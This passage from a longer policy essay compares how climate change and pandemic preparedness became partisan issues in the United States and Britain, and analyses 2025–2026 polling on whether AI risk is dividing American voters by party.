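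Britain had an oil industry too, yet its main parties agreed on climate policy for much longer. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, called for action at the UN in 1989. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which made deep emissions cuts a legal duty, passed its final Commons vote by 463 to 3 under a Labour government. A 2021 Pew survey, cited by AI Impacts, found no significant difference between left and right in seven of 17 countries, including Britain, while the gap in the United States was almost twice as large as anywhere else. The question was about willingness to change one's way of life, not support for a particular law.

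British coal mining had nearly disappeared by 2008, and most mining areas had traditionally voted Labour. Conservatives therefore had fewer voters to protect from climate policy than Republicans did in Texas or Wyoming. Britain's tight limits on campaign spending also made candidates less dependent on industry money. Thatcher's early support for climate action may have helped, but Bush gave similar support in the United States and his party abandoned it within a few years.

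Even the British consensus eventually broke down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. But 17 years of agreement had given investors time to build wind farms, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Advocates who can only delay a split between the parties may still achieve a lot before it happens.

### Progress despite polarisation

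Heninger argues that partisanship made environmentalism less effective, because fewer major laws passed and each new president reversed the previous one's executive actions. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* gives a more optimistic account of the same history. It credits decades of patient organising for the Inflation Reduction Act, whose climate provisions could have cost from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than a trillion. Elegant policies such as a national carbon price mostly failed, but subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants did well enough. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, when the essay appeared.

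Public concern also grew. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 44% of Americans said they worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record high. Only 6% of Republicans said so, the lowest share ever, but rising concern among Democrats and independents more than offset the decline among Republicans. A cause can therefore gain support nationally while losing almost all of its support in one party.

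The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve taxes and spending by a simple majority. Republicans used the same procedure three years later to cut its clean-energy tax credits. They could not undo the fall in the price of solar power, much of which was due to Chinese manufacturing. Under polarised politics, policy did the most lasting good when it helped make a technology cheap enough to stay in use after a change of government.

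### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI regulation faces the same basic political problems as climate policy. A few rich companies and their investors would bear much of the cost, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. Countries also hesitate to restrain themselves if their rivals won't. Every senator who voted on the Byrd-Hagel resolution, Democrats included, opposed a treaty that would have exempted China from emissions limits, so a treaty that slowed American AI but not Chinese AI would probably fail too.

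AI looks more like the ozone problem than climate change in that fewer actors need to be regulated. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that climate change has billions of emitters, whereas only a handful of companies and one or two dozen countries matter for advanced AI, at least for now. That makes rules easier to enforce. But OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for their survival in a way that DuPont did not depend on CFCs. The essay also notes that people hope AI will cure cancer, which nobody expected of fossil fuels, and that such promised benefits make restraint harder to defend.

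Some leaders of the AI industry have warned the public about AI, so conservatives can't easily dismiss the warnings as hostility to business. This is the most encouraging difference from climate change, but it is smaller than it looks, because by 2009 BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips belonged to a coalition that supported cap and trade, and ExxonMobil's chief executive had endorsed a carbon tax. House Republicans still voted almost unanimously against the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill. In September 2026 Trump likewise dismissed the AI executives' call for a slowdown and compared fear of AI to the "Global Warming Scam".

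Floods and heatwaves haven't ended the partisan split over climate change, so a visible AI disaster might not unite the parties either, as AI safety advocates may hope. Worry about climate change did rise by at least five points after each of the three winters that most Americans found unusually warm, according to Gallup. An AI accident might have more effect because investigators could trace it to one company within days. But that would also give politicians someone to blame, and Leifeld and Fisher argue that blame makes a subject worth fighting over.

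Climate scientists can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide, and they reached a strong consensus about the cause of warming. AI researchers have no similar way to measure the risk that people will lose control of AI, and they disagree about how large it is. Better evidence about that risk would help officials choose sensible rules, but the history of climate politics gives little reason to expect that it would prevent a partisan split.

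The most important difference between climate change and AI safety may be time. The parties took about 20 years after Hansen's testimony to become deeply divided, and climate advocates had decades afterwards to wait for cheaper technology. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, its critics won't have time to recover from a similar series of defeats. Second Thoughts expresses doubt that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, so market forces may not make up for weak safety policy as they did for solar power. A requirement to test AI models is also a regulation rather than a tax or a subsidy, so its supporters probably couldn't pass it through reconciliation. They would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which climate advocates never got for a limit on carbon.

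## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Unlike climate change, which does its damage over decades and in scattered places, COVID-19 was a disaster that all Americans lived through together. It killed 100,000 Americans in about four months, after both parties had spent nearly twenty years voting to prepare for something like it. If a visible catastrophe brings parties together, COVID-19 should have done so.

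### Preparedness under Bush and Obama

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed a series of biodefence laws. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a short history from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, lists three under George W. Bush. The first, a 2002 bioterrorism act, passed the Senate by 98 votes to 0. The second, Project BioShield, passed the Senate by 99 to 0 in 2004 and gave drug companies a government buyer for treatments that had no ordinary market. The third, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, created ASPR. Bush also asked for $7.1 billion in 2005 to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress gave him most of it.

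Obama's administration kept these programmes, obtained $5.4 billion from Congress in 2014 to fight Ebola, and set up a White House team for global health threats.

Before COVID-19, voters were less united than Congress. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) cites research showing that Republicans worried more about Ebola than Democrats did while Obama was president, and were less likely to get the H1N1 flu vaccine. The agreement in Congress also involved fairly little spending. In 2018 and 2019, public health experts asked for hundreds of millions of dollars more, warning that programmes created after 2001 had become dangerously weak, but according to HealthLeaders, Congress did not act on the warnings.

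### The split of March 2020

In the first half of February 2020, Gallup found Republicans slightly more worried than Democrats about catching the virus. A month later, Democrats were 31 points more worried. The table shows the gap in later polls. Its figures come from Gallup's February to April polls, Pew Research Center (including its 2020 report *More Americans say they are regularly wearing masks in stores*), the health research organisation KFF, ABC7 Chicago's *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned*, and *A Social Cognitive Theory Approach to Understanding Parental Attitudes and Intentions*.

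| | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about exposure | 3–16 February 2020 | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| | 2–13 March 2020 | 73 | 42 | 31 |
| | 30 March–2 April 2020 | 84 | 64 | 20 |
| Major threat to public health | 10–16 March 2020 | 59 | 33 | 26 |
| | 13–19 July 2020 | 85 | 46 | 39 |
| Usually wear a mask in shops | 4–10 June 2020 | 76 | 53 | 23 |
| | 3–16 August 2020 | 92 | 76 | 16 |
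| Would accept a vaccine | September 2020 | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Had at least one dose | September 2021 | 90 | 58 | 32 |

Gallup changed the wording of its question after February, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shift. The parties took about ten years to move that far apart on whether global warming had begun.

Democrats were more likely to live in the cities that the virus hit first, which could explain some of the early gap but not most of it. In July, 46% of Democrats in counties with few deaths called the virus a major threat to their own health, compared with 32% of Republicans in counties with at least 100 deaths. Gadarian and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people on 20–23 March and compared Democrats with Republicans of similar age, income, education and location. Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely to be avoiding contact with others and 12 points more likely to be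 avoiding gatherings. Neither income nor education made as much difference to either habit. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses to show that the gap lasted until at least February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying.

In July 2020, 88% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to the economy. But the parties disagreed about the danger to health, which President Trump had played down.

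Trust in the president probably explains much of the early split. Between February and March, the share of Democrats confident that the government could handle an outbreak fell from 75% to 43%, while the Republican figure barely moved from 86%. Republicans had likewise worried more about Ebola under Obama. But the party in power can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans did not become the more worried party under Biden. In October 2021, KFF (2021) found that 46% of vaccinated Democrats and 25% of vaccinated Republicans were worried about getting sick. By then, each party's supporters seem to have settled on an attitude to the virus.

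Republicans could still change their behaviour. Their mask use rose by 23 points in the summer of 2020, after Trump wore a mask in public and urged others to do the same. The virus was also spreading quickly through the South at the time, which may explain part of the increase.

Vaccines fit the theory of elite cues less well. Trump's administration funded their rapid development through Operation Warp Speed, and Republican legislators praised the programme's success, according to *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter*. Their supporters were still much less willing than Democrats to be vaccinated, though 59% of Republicans had received a dose by October 2021. Vaccinated people in the two parties disagreed more sharply over whether vaccination was an obligation. Among these, 73% of Republicans called it a personal choice, while 81% of Democrats saw it as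 everyone's responsibility.

### Canada's parties agreed

Canadian politicians had no such disagreement for their supporters to copy. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) examined all 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by federal members of parliament between January and late March 2020 and found none suggesting that people were exaggerating the danger. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the three main national parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they practised social distancing, after controlling for ideology and demographics.

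Ideology did make some difference. Consistently left-wing Canadians scored 0.87 on a scale of perceived severity from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for consistently right-wing ones. The consensus between parties lasted through the first and most uncertain months, but in early 2022 some Conservative politicians supported truckers who blocked central Ottawa in protest at vaccine mandates.

The comparison suggests that a disaster doesn't have to divide voters, at least at first, but won't make hostile leaders agree. An AI accident would probably unite Americans only if party leaders chose to treat it as a common danger, and in September 2026 they took opposite sides over AI risk within days.

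### Public health powers

Republican opposition soon turned to the officials responding to the virus. At least 26 states passed laws in 2021 that limited public health powers, according to KFF Health News. At least 16 of them restricted officials' power to order masks, quarantines or isolation, and at least 17 banned vaccine mandates or passports or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid. Biden said such laws were part of the reason he announced broad federal vaccine mandates that September (MPR News (2021)), which gave opponents more to object to.

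These laws will still apply if the next virus is far deadlier. Emergency orders had kept people from work, school and church services, and legislators responded by weakening the powers behind those orders. The Knesset raised similar objections to its commissioner for future generations, though he had imposed no comparable losses on the public.

### The pandemic money in Congress

Biden asked for $30 billion in 2021 to prevent future pandemics, as part of a large social spending bill, Build Back Better. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reports that in September the White House reduced its request to $15 billion, as a first instalment of a $65 billion plan. The bill then moving through Congress contained about $10 billion, with $7 billion for general needs such as health departments' staff and computers and $3 billion for laboratories, vaccines and treatments.

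*Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022), by the think tank IFP, puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens once a century, the average cost is $160 billion a year, and IFP argues that the government could reasonably spend that much on prevention. This assumes that the spending would prevent every such pandemic. If it prevented one in ten, it would be worth $16 billion a year.

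Republicans opposed Build Back Better, but Democrats controlled Congress and cut its pandemic prevention funding themselves to fit a smaller budget. The same bill kept about $550 billion for climate, according to Slow Boring's *We need to try harder to prevent the next pandemic*. Climate was by far the more polarised cause, but Democrats had activists, donors and voters who would punish them for dropping it. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said pandemic prevention had less organised advocacy and was less "sexy". The Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed in 2022, contained the climate money but no comparable fund for pandemics.

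Cheaper measures did better. The Democrat Patty Murray and the Republican Richard Burr wrote a bill that reorganised preparedness and created a White House pandemic office, and Congress passed a version of it in December 2022. Biden later requested $20 billion over five years (Healio, 2024) but did not get it. In March 2024 the agency that develops vaccines and treatments with drug companies was set to receive an extra $65 million, according to Axios (2024).

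### Guarding Against Pandemics

Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder, tried to supply the missing advocacy by funding Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group led by his brother Gabe. The group campaigned for the full $30 billion. One of its goals was being able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of detecting an outbreak, according to The American Prospect.

The group worked with Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, to support a Democratic president's request in a bill that no Republican would vote for. It had to support that bill because the money was in it. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research organization, labels the group "left-leaning". After FTX failed, Bankman-Fried said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had hidden the Republican donations. Because those donations were hidden, they couldn't persuade voters that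 the cause had support from both parties, though they may have won private access to politicians.

### Carrick Flynn's primary

In 2022 Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, tried to get Carrick Flynn, an advocate of pandemic prevention, elected to Congress. Flynn grew up poor in Oregon, studied law at Yale and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research. He ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th district. His campaign manager told Willamette Week (2022), a Portland newspaper, that he was running "to ensure we never go through another pandemic like this again".

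Voters mostly met Flynn through television advertising. Some of the early ads praised his support for seniors and his commitment to public service but didn't explain why his donor, a cryptocurrency billionaire, cared. By late April, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside money, and OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that nearly everyone was asking what the billionaire wanted. An NPR report carried by GPB mentions talk of "buying a congressman" and a tweet that cast Flynn as the Manchurian Candidate, a fictional politician under someone else's control. Flynn said he found it hilarious.

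Flynn's opponents made the money an issue. Matt West, a rival for the nomination, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission accusing Flynn and Bankman-Fried of illegal coordination. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that the two had never met and that the spending was "all benevolent".

House Majority PAC, which helps Democrats win general elections, then began spending $1 million to support Flynn, days after Bankman-Fried gave it $6 million, according to Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire*. The PAC told HuffPost that it thought Flynn was electable. The political arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which supported another candidate, state representative Andrea Salinas, was furious.

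Protect Our Future also spent nearly $940,000 attacking Salinas. She won the primary on 17 May with about 37% of the vote to Flynn's 18%. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the total spent on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, including over $11 million from Protect Our Future. Based on the votes counted by then, that was $1,217 per vote, compared with $101 for Salinas.

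The result doesn't show that the money lost him votes. Flynn had never held office, and he came second in a field of nine Democrats. He also campaigned badly. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he annoyed environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. The Supreme Court's draft abortion ruling leaked just as Salinas was advertising her support for abortion rights.

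Protect Our Future had better results with less conspicuous choices. Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022) lists $1.9 million for Lucy McBath in Georgia and $1 million for a race in Ohio. McBath and the Ohio candidate, Shontel Brown, were sitting members of Congress and both won, though they might have won without the money. Money seems most useful when a candidate already has local supporters who can vouch for them. Flynn had few, so he became best known for his donor.

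The damage to the cause is clearer than the damage to Flynn. Salinas won the seat, so advocates of pandemic prevention had paid to attack a future member of Congress who might have been an ally. FTX's collapse that November then tied their main political donor to a fraud. Competition between the parties can't explain the hostility in Oregon, because it came from other Democrats. The AI super PACs of 2026 used the same method on a larger scale.

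### Gain-of-function research

Biosecurity advocates worried long before COVID-19 about gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or dangerous, usually to learn which natural strains to fear or how to design vaccines. If an altered pathogen escaped, it could cause the kind of pandemic the research was meant to help prevent. The Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this work in 2014, and the first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017.

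The politics changed when many Republicans came to believe that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American research money. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend risky projects, and in July 2026 his administration ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

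In *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, Salgado (2026) makes the conservative case for the ban. She treats a laboratory leak as the almost certain origin of COVID-19 and presents the ban as a response to it and to the "petty dictators" who shut down the country. The day after the announcement, Anthony Fauci, former head of the government's infectious disease institute, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee and repeatedly refused to answer questions, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

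The policy gives biosecurity advocates much of what they wanted. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, says the policy bans funding for seven kinds of research, including experiments that help pathogens spread or evade the immune system and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. It also covers "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that might threaten every natural organism. An independent board will review doubtful projects, and violators can lose access to new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

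Some long-standing supporters of tighter rules are uneasy about the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A future president could also revoke the policy without a vote in Congress.

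Democrats also moved to regulate such research. Murray and Burr's bill included a section on updating the rules, and Biden's administration issued stricter ones in 2024. But Republicans had a stronger political motive for a ban. A ban restrains the scientists and health officials whom many Republicans blame for the pandemic, while a vaccine mandate gives those officials power over everyone else. Someone who distrusts the officials can therefore favour the ban and oppose the mandate, however dangerous they think pandemics are.

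### The World Health Organization

Distrust of health authorities also turned Republicans against the World Health Organization (WHO). Trump began to withdraw the United States from the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of mishandling the outbreak and deferring to China. Biden stopped the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump ordered a new one on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026.

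In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged Biden to reject a proposed WHO pandemic agreement, partly because they thought it threatened American sovereignty. Other governments adopted it a year later. The Trump administration remained opposed, even though the text explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

Leaving the WHO is hard to reconcile with the fear of laboratory leaks. The United States can refuse to pay for dangerous experiments abroad, but it can't stop those that other governments fund. That would require an international arrangement, which the United States has less influence over from outside the WHO.

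### Preparedness in 2026

Programmes that make no demands on ordinary people still have supporters in both parties. Trump asked Congress to cut $3.6 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), including its preparedness centre, and negotiators from both parties refused (CT Mirror (2026)). His next budget request would cut emergency preparedness grants to states and cities by more than half, to $350 million, according to NACCHO, which represents local health departments.

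In July, the administration's own health agencies estimated that they would need $53.5 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. They published the estimate during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and soon after a hantavirus outbreak.

The core powers in the 2006 preparedness act expired in 2023. On 24 November 2026 Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had worked on the draft Great American AI Act, and Neal Dunn, a Republican doctor from Florida, introduced a bill to renew them. In the announcement, Trahan talks about measles, flu and local hospitals, while Dunn talks about Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026).

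## Whether AI risk has divided American voters by party

Democrats now worry more about AI than Republicans do by most measures, but this gap began to open months before Trump called fear of AI a hoax in posts in September 2026. His posts don't seem to have divided voters the way COVID-19 did, when a gap of about 30 points opened between Democrats and Republicans within a month.

Polls on "AI risk" measure at least four things: how concerned people are about AI, whether they think it could wipe out humanity, what rules they want, and which party or leader they trust to handle it. Voters can split by party on one of these but not the others. For example, a Republican may fear extinction, want safety tests, oppose pausing AI development because of China, and still trust Trump on AI more than any Democrat.

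### Concern before September 2026

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but the share who were concerned had fallen nine points since 2023, while Democrats' concern had grown steadily. Because the parties were moving in opposite directions, their similar figures don't show lasting agreement.

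Other surveys from 2025 also found small partisan differences. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. In its survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society. The University of Wisconsin published these results in mid-2026, but the interviews took place in October 2025, so they don't show what voters thought just before Trump's posts. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt the economy more than help it.

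By March 2026 the parties' feelings about AI were much further apart. In an NBC News survey, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans viewed AI negatively (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). That 23-point gap existed six months before Trump called the danger a hoax. But AI is a broader subject than AI risk, and a Democrat could dislike it because of electricity bills or the billionaires who sell it.

### Why two polls don't make a trend

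In May 2026, the online polling firm YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) put the figures at 76% and 54% in late September. These figures do not establish that Trump's posts caused the 14-point drop among Republicans, or that no Democrats changed their minds.

But the September figures come from a different pollster, AP-NORC, which draws its panel from a random sample of households and interviews some people by telephone. YouGov uses volunteers who signed up to take surveys. Only 2% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's, so the samples or questions probably differed in ways unrelated to Trump. The steady Democratic figure makes a real Republican shift more plausible, since a general difference in method should have affected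 both parties, but the two pollsters may reach different kinds of Republicans.

The wording of the question matters even more for extinction. These national figures all come from 2026:

- 27% of registered voters thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction, as The Argument found in May and June.
- 63% of adults saw a *real possibility* that AI could destroy humanity, according to a September Politico poll quoted by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
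- 73% were *very or somewhat concerned* that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly answer no to the first question and yes to the other two, so the near-tripling in these results over four months doesn't show that fear of extinction rose that much.

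### Questions asked more than once

Measuring change requires asking the same question again, preferably of the same people. Our World in Data notes that few surveys on AI do this. The table shows four repeated questions with results by party or ideology. The first three come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of about 1,300 adults in February–March and again in June–July 2026. The last comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026 and groups people by ideology.

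| | Democrats or liberals (%) | Republicans or conservatives (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 → 80 | 53 → 58 | 24 → 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57 → 69 | 39 → 54 | 18 → 15 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 45 → 41 | 38 → 36 | 7 → 5 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity | 42 → 61 | 45 → 44 | −3 → 17 |

The Annenberg figures are the best evidence about the months before September, because 93% of the first group answered again. Opposition to data centres rose quickly, by at least 12 points in each party, which is too much to be chance. The subject was getting a great deal of attention at the time. The changes on the other two questions are small enough to be noise, and so is the slight narrowing of the gaps between the parties on all three.

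The Annenberg survey also suggests that many people haven't made up their minds. The correlation between people's first and second answers, given four months apart, was 0.64 for AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. People whose answers vary this much are open to persuasion by a party leader, a news story or a neighbour.

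YouGov has asked its question over a longer period, and the results show a division. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points, entirely because their own concern had risen. Opinion on climate change split in a similar order, with most of the early change among Democrats and a collapse in Republican concern later.

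Quinnipiac and Gallup have also repeated questions, though most of the figures are national. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in less than a year, to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, so two weeks of frightening headlines and presidential mockery hardly changed the national figure. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as the 40% in 2023.

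Gallup also found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. They were still the most trusting group, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans were steadily becoming more favorable to the industry.

### After Trump's posts

Several pollsters surveyed voters in the two weeks after Trump's posts of 14 September. YouGov asked on 18–21 September how serious the risks of AI were, and published the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politico polled over 2,000 adults and compared Kamala Harris's 2024 voters with Trump's, as Landymore (2026) describes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In a survey published as *Trump and AI* (2026), an unnamed pollster asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September whether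 safety or innovation mattered more.

| September 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are "very serious" (YouGov) | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| AI is advanced enough that we should pause development (Politico)* | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (Politico)* | 70 | 60 | 10 |
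| Safety should come before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80 | 73 | 7 |

*\* Harris voters and Trump voters.*

The gap in the top row is more than three times as large as the gap in the bottom row. A campaigner could use this table to argue that AI safety has bipartisan support, and an opponent could use it to argue that AI fear is a Democratic obsession.

The gap in the bottom row is small partly because hardly anyone objects to "safety", and people could choose it without giving anything up. The same is true of a Fox News (2026) poll from May, in which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. Fewer Republicans agree when a question includes a trade-off. According to Goddard's summary of the Politico poll, Trump voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over China, and Americans were split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind.

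But Republicans don't always oppose AI safety rules when a poll question mentions a drawback. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". If three in ten adults are Republicans, at least 53% of Republicans must have agreed, even if every other adult did too. The share is almost certainly higher, since some Democrats and independents must have said no. Republicans seem less worried about slower AI development than about losing to China.

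Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, and less to the environment. One Republican they interviewed, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, worried that AI would make people lazy and reduce personal connections, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me." Whether a poll counted her as concerned would depend on whether it asked about AI's effects or its speed of development.

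### How a gap can widen while both parties worry more

The gap between the parties can also depend on how strongly voters must feel to be counted as concerned. Suppose a pollster asks voters in each party whether they are very concerned, somewhat concerned or not concerned about AI, then repeats the question a year later. In either year, the size of the gap may depend on whether the pollster counts only the very concerned or also includes the somewhat concerned.

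| | Democrats, first year | Democrats, second year | Republicans, first year | Republicans, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 30 | 50 | 20 | 28 |
| Somewhat concerned | 40 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Not concerned | 30 | 15 | 35 | 22 |

Concern has grown in both parties. The gap between them in the share who are "very concerned" has more than doubled, from 10 points to 22. But the share who are at least "somewhat concerned" has risen from 70% to 85% among Democrats and from 65% to 78% among Republicans, so that gap has grown only from 5 points to 7.

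Question wording may partly explain why YouGov's 24-point gap is so much larger than Politico's 10-point one. YouGov's "very serious" category mostly includes alarmed people, while Politico's "at least a moderate chance" also includes the mildly worried. However, Democrats weren't more likely to be among the most alarmed in every poll. In Politico's, 17% of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to say so.

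The lower bar may matter more for legislation, because a senator mainly needs to know that most voters in their state won't object. The higher bar is a better guide to who will volunteer, donate or vote in a primary because of AI.

### Whether Trump moved Republicans

Republicans did not follow Trump closely on AI. In the likely-voter survey, which began the day after his posts, 77% of Republicans approved of the way he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. If they had followed him closely, the two approval ratings should have been about the same, especially since the question about his overall performance came first and reminded them of their loyalty.

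Some Republicans also knowingly differed from Trump. In the same survey, 73% of Republicans put safety first and 42% thought Trump put innovation first. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Republicans held both opinions. Only 28% thought he prioritized safety.

These figures show that Republicans hadn't lined up behind Trump within two days, but learning a party's position can take longer than that. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, has asked whether people view AI favourably in several surveys. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) gives these results for Republicans:

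| | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 55 | 38 | +17 |
| September 2026 | 47 | 48 | −1 |
| 1–5 October 2026 | 54 | 39 | +15 |

The rise between September and October looks like the effect of a strong cue from political leaders. Trump had also held a summit for technology executives, where he argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. But the rise only returned Republicans to their December level, and it's at least as likely that the warnings from AI executives had frightened some of them for a few weeks before the effect wore off.

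People who aren't Republicans became more favourable too. Net favourability among all Americans rose ten points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans made up about 40% of the sample, their 16-point rise accounts for 6.4 of those points, so net favourability among everyone else must have risen by about six. Democrats and independents are unlikely to have changed their views to please Trump, and 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about his summit or the order he signed there, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Chance may also have contributed to the Republican rise, because with about 400 Republicans in each survey, sampling error alone could produce a swing of up to 14 points.

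Republicans also heard competing messages in September. Elon Musk had backed the call to slow down, and Navigator found that more Republicans viewed him favourably than unfavourably, by 31 points. The other executives who gave the warnings had far less standing with voters of any party. Two-thirds of Americans didn't know who Sam Altman was, and 83% didn't know Dario Amodei.

YouGov found that 45% of conservatives were worried about extinction in 2023 and 44% in September 2026, so Trump may have had no effect. But liberals became much more worried over those years, and conservatives might have too if their leaders had encouraged it. A leader can divide voters by keeping supporters' views the same while other voters' views change. Without a figure from the summer of 2026, nobody can tell whether conservatives' worry rose and fell back or never rose.

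A better test would be to ask the same people the same question about AI risk shortly before and after the posts. Annenberg's panel comes close. It has two sets of responses from before September, and a third would show whether the Republicans who wanted more regulation in July still wanted it after their president called the danger a hoax.

### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted Republicans and 39% trusted neither. In NBC's March poll, those figures were 19%, 20% and 33%. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. By comparison, Republicans led by 14 points on crime and Democrats by 14 on healthcare.

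Polls on which party voters trust with AI give different results when voters can't answer "neither". When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. In AP-NORC's poll, which let people reject both, only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. Fox's question is closer to an election, where most voters have two serious choices. AP-NORC's is a better guide to whether those choices rest firmly on AI, and they don't seem to.

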